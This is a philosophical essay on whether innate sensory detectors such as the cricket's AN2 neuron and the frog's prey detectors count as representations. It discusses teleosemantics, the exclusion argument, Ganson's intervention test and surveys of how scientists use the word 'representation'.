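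In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) objects to Sober's assumption that a cause is relevant only if changing it would have changed the outcome. Suppose you cannot get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got you to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone. By Sober's standard, neither explains why you are still in London, though clearly both do.

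The same standard would make even parents' genes irrelevant to their offspring's traits. Suppose a dark moth has dark parents and lives where pale moths always die before they can breed. If its parents had carried the gene for pale wings, the moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. So by Sober's standard, its parents' genes don't help to explain its colour, which is absurd.

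Birch prefers a standard proposed by Michael Strevens. To explain an outcome, we take the most plausible story in which it doesn't occur and ask which events would have to be different for that story to be true. In one plausible story, our cricket ignores ultrasound because its ancestors lived where there were no bats. If that is the most plausible story, past danger from bats is part of the reason why the cricket does respond. In another, the cricket ignores ultrasound because of a rare mutation, and past danger from bats may not be part of the explanation. Under Strevens's standard, then, selection can explain an individual's traits, but whether it explains a given trait depends on which story we find most plausible.

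Ludwig has a deeper objection to Dretske's account, which applies even if selection does explain the cricket's wiring. On that account, R represents S only after selection or learning has recruited it, and by then R already causes E. R came to cause E because it indicated S beforehand, so its representing S comes too late to explain this. Similarly, a school may hire a woman as its French teacher because she speaks French, but not because she is its French teacher. Someone could reply that we mention the content to point to the earlier correlation. Ludwig answers that we might as well just mention the correlation.

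His objection applies to the trained rat as much as to the cricket, so it doesn't count against innate detectors in particular. But it does show that Dretske's model, as it stands, cannot give Artiga an explanation that appeals to what AN2 represents, which is what he needs. The model explains the cricket's wiring by what AN2 indicated.

### The tree and the firing pin

Ramsey raises a different objection to the model. He thinks a state can be recruited because it carries information and still not serve to inform anything.

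Ganson retells two of his examples. In one, someone plants a tree in a particular spot because a tree there makes afternoon shade on the porch more likely. The tree therefore carries information about the shade, but its job is to produce the shade, not to inform anyone about it. The example does little damage to Dretske's account, because the owner chose the tree for what it causes, whereas the states that interest Dretske are recruited because they correlate with something already there.

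The firing pin of a gun is a closer match to a detector. It strikes the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger. The designer needs a part that moves when, and only when, this happens, so the pin's movement carries information about the trigger. But the pin only passes on a push, and Ramsey says the information it carries "is not relevant to the job it performs". He thinks the same is true of a detector.

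Ramsey makes a similar point about bacteria that use magnetosomes, tiny magnetic structures inside the cell, to follow the Earth's magnetic field down to water with little oxygen. In a passage that Salay (2011) quotes in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, he denies that the bacterium's propellers use the magnetosomes to discover anything about the water. In his view, saying that one thing carries information about another means only that someone could learn about the second from the first. Salay gives the example of salt that dissolves when water falls on it. We could infer from the dissolving that a liquid is present, but the salt dissolves whether or not anyone makes the inference.

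Ramsey allows that a receptor's signal can represent when its information is relevant to the behaviour it produces, as when the signal is used in learning or inference. To answer him, someone who counts simple detectors as representations needs to find something about an innate response that depends on the information the signal carries, and not just on the signal causing the response.

### Explaining success

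Nicholas Shea thinks that representations mainly explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, which depends on what happens in the world, whereas Dretske wanted to explain why an internal state causes a movement. A true representation of a ball's path explains why I catch the ball, and not merely why my arm moves.

Artiga explains this with an example from Shea's book. A robot moves along a line, slows down as it approaches a point T, and stops there. Three of its components matter. The activity of the first, r, correlates with the robot's distance from its starting point. The second, δ, subtracts r from a fixed value t, so its activity correlates with the remaining distance to T. The third, a, controls the speed of the wheels, which falls as δ shrinks and is zero when δ is zero. If there is also a power source at T, the robot has kept running because it reached T in the past, which would give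 the components functions without a designer.

Suppose T is 10 metres from the start and r works by counting the turns of the wheels. After 4 metres, r stands at 4, δ stands at 6 and the robot is still moving quickly. At 10 metres, δ reaches zero and the robot stops at the power source, because r has represented its position correctly. Now suppose the wheels slip on a wet patch and make 2 metres' worth of turns without moving the robot forward. When r reaches 10, the robot has covered only 8 metres, and it stops 2 metres short of the power source. The subtraction and the control of the wheels still work correctly, but the robot fails because r represents it as being 10 metres along the line when it is only 8 metres along.

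Artiga explains the cricket's escape in the same way. Its receptor cells carry information about ultrasound, AN2 carries information about bats, and the cricket escapes by using both. Artiga sees no reason why content should explain success only in systems as flexible as those Shea's theory covers.

This explanation is less useful for the cricket than for the robot, though. We need to treat r and t as distances on the same scale to understand why subtracting one from the other gets the robot to T. In the cricket, as far as anyone knows, activity in the receptor cells simply excites AN2, and AN2's activity leads to a turn. But in both cases the outcome depends on how an internal state matches the world. Ganson has devised a test for that dependence.

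### Changing the correlation

Ganson adapts a test from Shea in which we change what a signal correlates with but keep its causes and effects inside the animal the same. If the behaviour then stops succeeding, we have evidence that its success depended on the information the signal carried. Ganson accepts that other considerations could outweigh this evidence.

Suppose a predator with an innate tendency to avoid brightly coloured insects comes across 100 of them. Ninety are harmful, and the other 10 are mimics that would make a good meal. The predator avoids all 100, and 90 of its avoidances are correct. The harmful insects then die out locally, and the next 100 it meets are all mimics. The same colours reach its eyes, the same cells fire and the same muscles move, so it avoids all 100 again. The share of correct avoidances has fallen from 90% to 0%, although the predator has not changed.

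Dretske used this kind of case to argue that the information doesn't explain the predator's behaviour, because the predator moves the same way when the information changes. Ganson agrees about the movements, but points out that we may also want to know why the predator used to avoid harm and now goes hungry among harmless insects. The causal chain inside the predator can't explain this difference, since it was the same both times.

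One strength of the example is that an insect's colours, not its harmfulness, cause the predator's visual state. The colours only correlate with harm, so the causal chain from them to the movement never includes what determines whether avoiding the insect is a good idea. A bat, by contrast, causes the ultrasound that reaches the cricket. Ganson says in a note that this difference doesn't affect the argument, because a signal can carry information about something that doesn't cause it.

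As a measure of success, however, the percentage of correct avoidances makes the argument look stronger than it is. The predator avoids every brightly coloured insect, so the percentage of correct avoidances has to equal the percentage of those insects that are harmful. If we cite that correlation to explain the success rate, we are giving the same number twice. We need a measure of success that the correlation doesn't simply repeat, such as how much the predator gains by avoiding these insects instead of eating them. Suppose that avoiding a harmful insect saves it 10 units of energy and missing a harmless one costs it 1 unit:

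| Harmful insects | Harmless mimics | Insects avoided | Correct avoidances | Net gain in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% | 890 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 450 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% | −100 |

With 10 harmful insects and 90 mimics, the predator is wrong nine times out of ten but still does slightly better by avoiding them all. When only mimics are left, it loses 100 units by doing the same. Here the correlation, together with the size of the losses, also explains whether the response is worth having.

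When only the mimics remain, the predator's visual state may still carry information about harm, although Ganson says it no longer does. If some of the dull-coloured insects nearby are harmful, bright colours now lower the probability of harm. The state then still carries information about harm, but the predator fails because the correlation is the reverse of the one its response suits. For the response to succeed, the state has to raise the probability of the condition that the response suits, not merely carry information about it.

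Ganson also applies the test to plants. Some plants use the length of the night to tell the season, and flower growers use artificial light to make them bloom at the wrong time of year. The light still has its usual effect on the plant's receptors, and the receptors have theirs on flowering, but the return of the light no longer correlates with the right season. This case is less clear-cut than the mimics, because the growers also change when the light reaches the plant.

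### Is the correlation enough?

Ganson's test shows that Dretske was wrong to say that the information carried by innate detectors plays no part in explaining behaviour. It is less clear that the test shows these detectors to be representations. We explained the predator's losses by saying that harmful insects used to have bright colours and now only harmless ones do, without having to say that the predator's visual state was false when it saw a mimic. Ganson separates the question of whether information helps explain behaviour from the question of how a state can be inaccurate, and addresses only the first.

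He also argues that biologists explain behaviour in this way. For example, when tiger moths hear a bat's calls, they produce ultrasonic clicks that jam its sonar. This response is highly rigid, but researchers in sensory ecology, the study of how organisms get and use information about their surroundings, treat it as a clear case of using information. If the bats disappeared and other high-pitched noises filled the air, the moths would go on clicking to no purpose. As Ganson notes, Burge grants that the moth's behaviour depends on information and denies only that we need to mention accuracy as well. This leaves open whether content adds anything to a full account of causes, correlations and functions.

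Ganson replies to Ramsey that a receptor has a function that the firing pin doesn't have. Some molluscs close their shells when it suddenly goes dark, because a shadow may mean a predator. In a place without predators, their receptors would still make them close, but every closure would be a false alarm. By contrast, a gun works as designed if it fires when someone presses the trigger, and the pin's movement doesn't have to match any further condition in the world.

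But some reflexes are like the gun in this respect. A very loud sound makes muscles in the human middle ear contract, which protects the inner ear. The sound is itself the danger, so we can't break the correlation between them. The same goes for the pupil, which has to adjust to the light itself. Ganson still counts the signals in these reflexes as carrying information, because they have the same sender and receiver structure as his other cases. He thinks this gives us a unified account of why such reflexes work. This may be a reason to count them, but the intervention test alone gives us no more reason to count them than to count the firing pin.

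It is also easy to build a gun that passes Ganson's test. Suppose a farmer stretches a wire across the path to the henhouse and ties it to the trigger of a gun. Of the next 100 animals to walk into the wire, 90 are foxes and 10 are neighbours' dogs, so 90 of the gun's 100 shots are ones the farmer wanted. Then the foxes leave the area and only dogs come down the path. The wire, the trigger and the pin work as before, but the proportion of wanted shots falls from 90% to 0%. By this test, we have the same evidence that information was at work in the gun as in the predator.

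Every moving part of this gun passes the test, including the firing pin. So does every link in the cricket's escape, from the eardrum to the steering muscles, because each would keep doing the same thing if ultrasound stopped indicating bats. Ganson set out to distinguish representations from states that merely relay causes, and the test alone doesn't do that.

It does better when combined with Dretske's idea of recruitment. The farmer put the wire across the path because foxes come that way, so the wire is there because of what it correlates with. The gunsmith made the pin without any thought of foxes. Likewise, selection seems to have shaped AN2's sensitivity to ultrasound because ultrasound indicated bats, but there is no similar reason to think that selection recruited the steering muscles for what they indicate.

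This view implies that the pull on the wire represents a fox. Dretske could accept this, since he already says that the strip in a thermostat represents the temperature. Ganson limits his claim to biological receptors, but this excludes the wire because of where it came from, not because of what it does. Critics who find it absurd that a wire should represent a fox will want to know what AN2 does for the cricket that the wire doesn't do for the farmer.

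## If causes and functions explain the behaviour, does content add anything?

A critic can accept that AN2's correlation with bats helps to explain the cricket's behaviour and still see no need for content. If causes, correlations and natural selection explain the turn completely, saying that the firing represented a bat seems to add nothing.

### The exclusion argument

Burge objects that attributing accuracy conditions to simple sensory states adds nothing to a causal and functional explanation of behaviour. Invoking these conditions, he writes, "gains no empirical traction, yields no empirical illumination", so we have no reason to believe that the states represent anything. Rescorla argues similarly about bacteria that steer by the Earth's magnetic field. Biochemistry explains how they move, and he calls talk of truth conditions here "an explanatory flourish, not a serious contribution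 to good explanation".

Artiga reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Something is a representation only if supposing that it is one has some explanatory value.
2. We can explain detectors completely by their non-representational properties, such as reliable correlations and biological functions.
3. If we can explain something completely in this way, supposing that it involves representations has no explanatory value.
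4. Therefore, detectors are not representations.

Most people in the debate accept the first premise in some form. Artiga thinks teleosemanticists also have to accept the second, because they hold that a state represents in virtue of facts that are not themselves representational. The third premise relies on the general idea that a complete explanation leaves nothing for further facts to explain. Suppose a meteorologist completely explains why it rained in Paris last Monday by giving the exact position of every cloud over the city and the forces acting on it. Adding that God wanted it to rain would explain nothing further.

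### Two descriptions of the same thing

Artiga rejects the third premise. He thinks a complete explanation makes another superfluous only if the two are independent. God's wishes would be independent of the clouds. But we can explain why a pond froze by describing how H2O molecules lock into a lattice, without using the word "water". This doesn't show that the pond contained no water, because water is H2O.

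If teleosemantics is true, the same applies to detectors. For AN2's firing to represent a bat is simply for it to stand between a producer and a consumer with the right functions. So when we explain behaviour by citing those functions, we are already citing the representation under another description. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument against teleosemantics is therefore assuming that the theory is false.

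This defence works, but it gives us no reason to believe teleosemantics, and it would work equally well for a silly theory. Suppose someone claims that for an organ to want something just is for natural selection to have favoured the organ for bringing it about. The heart would then want to pump blood. If we object that the heart's function already explains what it does, they can reply that the function and the want are the same thing, so neither excludes the other, but we still shouldn't conclude that hearts want anything.

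We have independent evidence that water is H2O, but no such evidence for the heart's wants. People knew that water boils, freezes and dissolves salt long before they knew any chemistry, and its molecular structure turned out to explain these things. Teleosemanticists similarly have to show that producers, consumers and their functions explain what we already knew about representations, including how they can be false. If they succeed, that would support calling AN2's firing a representation, whereas the reply to the exclusion argument only removes an objection to calling it one.

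Artiga admits that whether the exclusion argument succeeds depends on whether teleosemantics is true. But he objects that people already disagreed about teleosemantics, so the argument does not advance the debate.

For readers who still think that citing functions makes content superfluous, he also argues that the first premise may demand too much. Representation should have explanatory value in general, but it doesn't have to be the most useful notion in every case. Similarly, a census counts a person who lives alone as a household. Describing her household's spending adds nothing to describing her own, but she still has a household, and the category is useful because other households contain several people.

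This fallback is reasonable, but it supports only a weak form of liberalism. If detectors represent even though their content explains nothing, they are only the marginal cases that Millikan compared to zero. The fallback can't support Artiga's claim in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that detectors play the explanatory role of representations as clearly as anything else does.

### Schulte's challenge

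Artiga lists Peter Schulte among the philosophers who use the exclusion argument. In *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, Schulte (2019) replies that this argument is different from the real explanatory challenge to the liberal view, and that Artiga does not adequately answer that challenge.

Ramsey had already made a similar distinction. His complaint about receptors is that they are only relays. In a passage that Artiga quotes, he says his complaint isn't that we can describe them in purely causal terms, so showing that two explanations are compatible doesn't answer it.

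In his later paper, Artiga credits Schulte with the objection that content adds nothing of value to a purely causal account of behaviour. Such an account traces the causes from the bat to the turn without mentioning functions.

Identifying representation with having certain functions doesn't answer this version of the objection. If water is H2O, and H2O doesn't help explain some event, then water doesn't help explain it either. Likewise, if content is identified with AN2's functions, and those functions don't help explain why the cricket turned, then neither does content. Artiga therefore has to show that functions explain something the causal chain does not.

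Artiga's example is a trap that lures clothes moths with a sex pheromone and eventually kills them. He says the moths keep flying towards it because something inside them represents a female that is ready to mate. There is no female in the trap, so a female can't be causing them to come. He adds that just saying moths are built in such a way that the pheromone attracts them doesn't explain their behaviour.

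Pheromone draws a male moth to a baited trap just as it would draw him to a mate. This causal explanation is complete even though the trap contains no female, but it doesn't explain why moths evolved to follow the pheromone. They evolved to follow it because ancestors that did so tended to find mates, so the evolutionary explanation has to mention females.

A critic could add correlations to the causal account. Artiga replies that the pheromone also correlates with many other things, such as night-time and the presence of other males, and perhaps better with traps than with females. Suppose a warehouse contains 200 traps and 50 females, all giving off the same pheromone. Four out of five sources are traps, but the moth's response is still for finding females. To explain why, the critic has to appeal to the response's function, which depends on what following the pheromone achieved in the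 past.

This answers the purely causal objection, because it raises a question that we need functions to answer. Shea's and Ganson's accounts of why behaviour succeeds also go beyond the causal chain. But the critic can adopt Burge's position that causes, correlations and functions together explain everything, so content is still unnecessary. Artiga replies that content is not something additional to these.

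So he has shown that functions help explain the behaviour, but he needs teleosemantics to conclude that content helps in the same way, and he had hoped to rely on that theory as little as possible in this paper. The reduction reply doesn't meet the explanatory challenge by itself. Even with the moth example added, it meets the challenge only for someone who already identifies content with functions.

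### How researchers found the signal in AN2

Even if content adds no facts beyond causes and functions, attributing it might help researchers discover those causes and functions. "XLVIII" and "48" stand for the same number, but multiplying with "48" is much easier. Similarly, thinking about what a neuron represents might prompt better questions than thinking about its functions.

Artiga's main example is the discovery about AN2's bursts, which he credits to researchers' search for the vehicle.

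Marsat's doctoral thesis, *Temporal coding and auditory processing in the prothoracic ganglion of crickets* (2006), includes these experiments, and in it he explains how the work began. He used sounds pitched like cricket song or bat calls and varied their loudness over time. He was struck by the bursts that ultrasound produced in AN2, and set out to measure how important they were compared with the isolated spikes.

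He tested how well bursts and isolated spikes each picked out features of the sound's changing loudness and its location. The bursts reliably signalled large increases in loudness and where the sound came from. He also compared the rates of bursts and isolated spikes with the strength of the cricket's behavioural response, which varied with the rate of bursts but not with the rate of isolated spikes.

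A researcher with no interest in content, who asked only which firing patterns drive the muscles, could have run much the same experiments but would have had less guidance about which of the countless possible sounds to try. Marsat had reason to use bat-like sounds because he took AN2 to be a bat detector.

The thesis frames the work in terms of information and behavioural relevance. It draws on Barlow's 1961 theory that sensory pathways should encode what matters most for behaviour, transform it to suit the rest of the nervous system, and leave out what is redundant. This theory leads to specific predictions about neurons. For example, AN1, which is tuned to the pitch of cricket song, encodes only the limited range of loudness rhythms found in songs, while AN2 encodes a wider range, as found in bats' calls. We need to mention songs and bats to understand this difference, but we can do so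 just by saying what each neuron is for.

Other work on the cricket uses similar language. *Bursting neurons and ultrasound avoidance in crickets* describes bursting as the key neural property that shapes the behaviour, and the rest of the title of *Flupyradifurone impairs the processing of sound signals by the ascending interneurons* describes these neurons as ones that "convey auditory information" to the brain. In *The structure and size of sensory bursts encode stimulus information*, Marsat and Pollack (2009) distinguished the information in a burst from the part of that information that affects the turn. A theory of content needs this distinction too, but they made it in terms of information and effects.

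Artiga argues that attributing content also suggests further questions, such as whether bursts help filter out noise, whether AN2's sensitivity changes with its surroundings, whether it responds to other predators, and whether other insects that bats hunt have similar mechanisms. These are good questions, but a researcher who thinks AN2 has the function of detecting bats would ask them too.

Artiga's example of how ants treat their dead is stronger. Different species probably recognise corpses by different chemicals, and they treat the corpses differently. Leafcutter ants put them in refuse chambers, fire ants scatter them around the nest, and *Strumigenys lopotyle* tends to arrange fragments in a ring around the entrance. Other species eat or bury them. No single chemical or movement is common to all these cases, but Artiga can group them by saying that all the ants represent a dead nestmate.

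Describing each species' stimulus and response would miss what the behaviours have in common. But we could also group the behaviours by their function of dealing with corpses, and Artiga acknowledges in a footnote that they share this function.

The reduction reply creates a more general problem for these examples, because if representing a corpse just is having certain functions, any prediction that follows from the content also follows from the functions. So Artiga can't treat content and functions as identical when answering Burge and then credit content with discoveries that the functions couldn't have led to. He can still say that thinking about content makes some discoveries easier.

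### Content as a way of thinking

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, gives an account of this practical benefit. Philosophers usually assume that representational explanations work by attributing a special property to part of the brain, and then try to define that property. Richmond thinks we can understand the explanations without doing this. He argues that the concept of representation lets scientists project the structure of one domain onto another.

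Suppose you find an unfamiliar computer and want to know how it works. You could think of some of its electrical pulses as 1s and others as 0s, and guess that one of its circuits adds numbers. You could then look for the parts that an adding circuit would need. Arithmetic is a model of the wiring, and thinking of the pulses as numbers helps you match the parts of the model to the parts of the machine.

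Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. They describe one part, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion. Richmond says his point holds whether or not the device really represents the Moon.

He calls his account realist, and the models he describes have to match something real. If you model a circuit as adding and its wiring doesn't correspond to addition, your model is wrong. But the model can be right about the wiring even if the circuit has no further property of representing numbers.

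The philosopher Frances Egan, author of *Deflating Mental Representation*, defends a deflationary view. She regards the everyday content we assign to a computational system's states as a gloss on the theory. The gloss helps us see how the computation explains the ability we're interested in, but it isn't part of the theory.

These views explain why scientists might talk about content whether or not detectors have any. Thinking of an AN2 burst as a message about a bat could remind a researcher to test bat-like sounds and look for something that receives the message. But if the neuron only distinguishes a bat from no bat, the researcher has little structure to project onto it. Talking about content should help much more with the cells that rats use to navigate, because a map of the surroundings suggests how those cells should relate to one another.

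### Information, usability and use

Researchers may also disagree about representation because they mean different things by the word. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it.

In the broadest sense, representation is information, so an internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. In this sense, your heart rate represents how excited you are, and every layer of an artificial neural network represents the network's input. Researchers can study the properties of these states without first settling what counts as a representation in a stricter sense.

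This usage leaves out much of what philosophers care about. Someone wearing glasses that swap left and right will reach to the wrong side for a cup. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but her visual states carry as much information about its position as they did before. Information also doesn't determine what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex might respond to an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and part of a texture, so on this usage it would represent all three.

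In a stricter usage, representation means usable information. The information has to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. A rat looking for food in a maze may have easily readable information about the texture of the walls that is of no use to it. Conversely, signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily use it.

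Researchers often test whether information is in a usable format with a linear decoder, which multiplies each cell's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that two cells are each on (1) or off (0), and there is food when exactly one of them is on. Together they carry complete information about whether there is food, but no linear decoder can extract it. Suppose a decoder gives the cells weights a and b and reports food when the total is above a threshold t. To detect food when only one cell is on, whichever it is, the decoder needs a > t and b > t. When both cells are off, the total is 0, so t must be at least 0 to avoid a false report. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the decoder wrongly reports food when both cells are on.

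Finally, some researchers reserve the word for information that the system uses, meaning that the state carrying it affects later processing or behaviour. AN2's bursts meet this standard, but as far as anyone knows, the firing rate within a burst does not.

Baker and colleagues think different usages of "representation" suit different research projects, so they don't consider the stricter ones more correct. Their distinctions can resolve some disputes, such as one between a neuroscientist who finds information in a cell and a colleague who points out that nothing uses it. But Burge's disagreement with Artiga remains, because Burge already accepts that simple animals use information.

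### What researchers say when asked

Artiga is somewhat encouraged by scientists who call detectors representations. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how willing researchers are to apply the word. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. The survey was completed by 736 people. Their reported statistics imply that, after exclusions, Favela and Machery analysed answers from about 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

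Participants read about experiments that recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures, including faces and houses. They then rated six descriptions of the activity on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The descriptions said that it represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. The experiments varied in four ways:

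| What the study examined | What participants read | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The response came from a single neuron or from a brain area | Little difference |
| Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| Function | The area's response merely correlated with the stimulus, or also contributed to a wider network | No evidence of a difference |
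| Error | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

A large majority in each field said that cognition involves representations. But in the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists were on average uncertain whether the activity they read about represented the stimulus. They were more willing to say that it responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. The answers clustered around the average, so the uncertainty didn't come from two opposing camps.

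This weakens Artiga's appeal to scientific usage. An area that responds only to faces has at least the input side of a detector, yet many researchers hesitated to say that it represented faces. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise, and consider whether scientists should reform or abandon it. But participants had only a short description of each experiment, so some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they needed more information.

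The results also provide little evidence about teleosemantics, because participants in the study of function learned that the area contributed to a network, but not that natural selection had favoured it for doing so. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker suggests comparing activity in a small process found in one species with activity in a large, evolutionarily old process, which would help show whether researchers care about a state's role in survival. He wants to keep the word "representation" for states that have more than a causal role, and would abandon it only if science had no interest in content that can be wrong.

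Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation*, objects that the concept could be useful even if it doesn't sort brain activity into representations and everything else. This follows naturally from his view that the concept helps scientists build models. An engineer can usefully think of voltages as numbers without having a rule for which voltages really represent numbers.

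Other responses clarify the word "representation" or severely restrict its use. *What are we talking about?* calls for a taxonomy of its uses that favours no theory and needn't assume that representations exist. *Representation crisis* (2024) defends an approach on which neural processes are not computational and people develop mental representations over their lives under the influence of their culture. It is hard to see how a cricket's neuron could represent anything on that approach.

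The answers about error seem the most damaging for liberals, because philosophers on both sides think that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Favela and Machery suggest that scientists' concept may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. But it isn't obvious that participants should have called the response to the house an error. Richmond notes that researchers disagree about whether the brain area represents only faces or a broader category. A participant who knew this could accept that brain states can be false and still not know whether this one was, because that depends on what the area's activity is supposed to represent.

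## Can a detector be wrong, and about what?

The simplest theory of content holds that a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible, because whatever the state represents must be present. When a loudspeaker rather than a bat makes AN2 fire, the firing represents the loudspeaker, so it is still correct. Artiga calls this the naive causal theory and gives its failure to allow for error as one reason why philosophers widely reject it.

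A detector also can't be wrong if each type of state represents all the kinds of thing that can cause it. Bats, loudspeakers and electrodes can all make AN2 fire, so its firing would mean "bat or loudspeaker or electrode" and would be true every time. To allow for error, a theory has to explain why the content includes bats but not the other causes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a list of alternatives joined by "or".

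Jerry Fodor tried to explain, without appealing to functions, how a representation can be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published a first version of his answer in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Suppose a cow on a dark night makes you think "horse". Fodor's idea is that cows can do this only because horses make you think "horse", whereas horses would do it even if cows never did. So on his account the thought means "horse", and it is mistaken when a cow causes it.

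Bats and loudspeakers make the cricket's AN2 neuron fire only because ultrasound does, so on this theory the firing would mean "ultrasound". Oddly, it would then be correct even when a loudspeaker caused it. An electrode, however, would make AN2 fire even if ultrasound had no effect on the neuron. Its power to do so doesn't depend on ultrasound's, so the theory has no obvious way to exclude electrodes from what the firing means.

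### How functions allow for error

In teleosemantics, the content of a detector's state depends on the conditions in which the response benefited the animal's ancestors. If those conditions are absent when the state occurs, the state is false.

Artiga gives the example of ants that carry their dead out of the nest. Choe and colleagues found that living ants also have the chemicals that trigger this behaviour, but give off others that suppress it. If a living ant failed to produce the suppressing chemicals, its nestmates would carry it out. Removing corpses keeps disease from spreading, so the response is for removing dead ants. If the signal inside the carriers means that a nestmate is dead, it would be false in this case.

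A detector's signal can be false more often than it is true, as in the invented example where a bat was near only 15% of the times AN2 fired. Selection can preserve such a signal because its errors do little harm, just as a predator can gain by avoiding a type of prey even when most of the animals it avoids are harmless mimics. A theory that took a signal's content from its most frequent cause would get these cases wrong.

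### What the frog's eye responds to

The frog became the standard example in this debate because it is easy to fool. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) notes that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one.

Lettvin and colleagues wanted to know what the frog's optic nerve carries to the brain. Earlier researchers had tested frogs' eyes mainly with spots of light, which would be a poor way to find cells that respond to particular kinds of object. Lettvin and colleagues planned to show their frogs things they would eat or flee from, as well as geometrical shapes. They surrounded the frog's eye with a grey metal hemisphere 14 inches across, placed small objects attached to magnets on its inner surface, and moved them with a larger magnet on the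 outside. As the objects moved, they recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from the fibres' endings in the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain.

Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. Each fibre responds to events in one part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Researchers measure the width of a receptive field in degrees, and 1 degree was about 3 mm on the hemisphere.

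| Group | Receptive field | What makes the fibre fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | About 2° | A sharp edge, moving or still |
| Convexity detectors | Somewhat larger | A small dark object with a curved boundary |
| Moving-edge detectors | About 12° | Any distinguishable edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming detectors | About 15° | A drop in brightness |

The convexity detectors responded to objects up to about 3 degrees wide. If the object stopped inside the receptive field, the detector kept firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response permanently. The detectors hardly responded to objects lighter than their background, and they did not respond to straight edges. When the experimenters moved a dark 8-degree square through a 7-degree field, the detector stayed silent if an edge entered first but fired well if a corner did.

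Lettvin and colleagues also tested the fibre with a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. The fibre didn't respond when they waved the photograph in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together. They admit they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

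The recordings don't show that these fibres make the frog snap. The frogs lay stretched out under a damp cloth, a position in which they don't try to move. Lettvin and colleagues worked out what each fibre measures from what excited it most, which covers only a detector's input.

### From the eye to the snap

Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues moved small black stripes around a common toad and counted how often it turned towards them. A stripe that moves lengthwise, like a worm, attracts toads, but the same stripe moving broadside on, which the researchers called an "antiworm", does not.

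Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared this behaviour with the activity of six classes of neuron. They started with a square 2.5 mm wide and stretched it in steps to ten times its length, either along its direction of movement or across it. They tested 20 toads and recorded 10 to 21 neurons of each class in other experiments.

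For worm-like stripes, all six classes had a correlation of 0.9 with the toads' behaviour. For antiworms, the correlation was 0.8 for the best class in the retina and between 0.2 and 0.5 for four others. Only T5(2), a class in the optic tectum, reached 0.9 for both. Each correlation is based on only five stripe lengths, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is weak evidence by itself.

Ewert's later experiments provide better evidence. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from toads that were free to move. When a worm-like stripe appeared to one side, a T5(2) neuron fired faster and faster, and the toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the firing rate peaked. When an antiworm appeared, the neuron fired once or twice and the toad stayed still.

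The researchers then damaged the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits the tectum. Afterwards the neuron no longer distinguished worms from antiworms, and neither did the toad, which treated every moving object as prey. In other experiments, they passed a current into the layer of the tectum that contains these neurons, and the toads began to hunt although no prey was there.

These results connect the neurons with hunting, but less closely than Nolen and Hoy connected AN2 with steering. A current in the tectum also excites neighbouring cells, and Ewert thinks several types of neuron together produce each movement. He also warns against calling T5(2) neurons worm detectors, because they prefer worm-like objects but respond to others too. He thinks "prey detectors" is more accurate.

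### A fly, food, or a small dark moving thing?

Philosophers usually simplify all this to a single signal that makes a frog snap. They have proposed at least three contents for it, which give different verdicts on the same snaps:

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | False | True | True |
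| A poisonous fly | True | False | True |
| A black disk on a magnet | False | False | True |
| An electrode, with nothing there | False | False | False |

"Fly" is the least plausible, because a frog is no worse off for catching a beetle. The serious dispute is between the other two.

Millikan looks at the signal's consumer, which is whatever aims the frog's tongue and swallows the catch. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it caught food, and it made no difference whether the food was dark. On her account, then, the signal means roughly "food", and it is false when a black disk sets it off.

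Neander bases the signal's content on the system that produces it. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain things by generating the signal, and it can respond only to properties that affect it. An object's size, darkness and motion affect the eye, but its nutritional value does not. So the signal means roughly "small dark moving thing", and it is true of the black disk, even though the frog gets no food by snapping at it. In Neander's view, a frog or toad misrepresents when its visual system fails to respond as it should. Ewert's toads with damage to the pretectal thalamus are a clear case, because their neurons responded strongly to antiworms.

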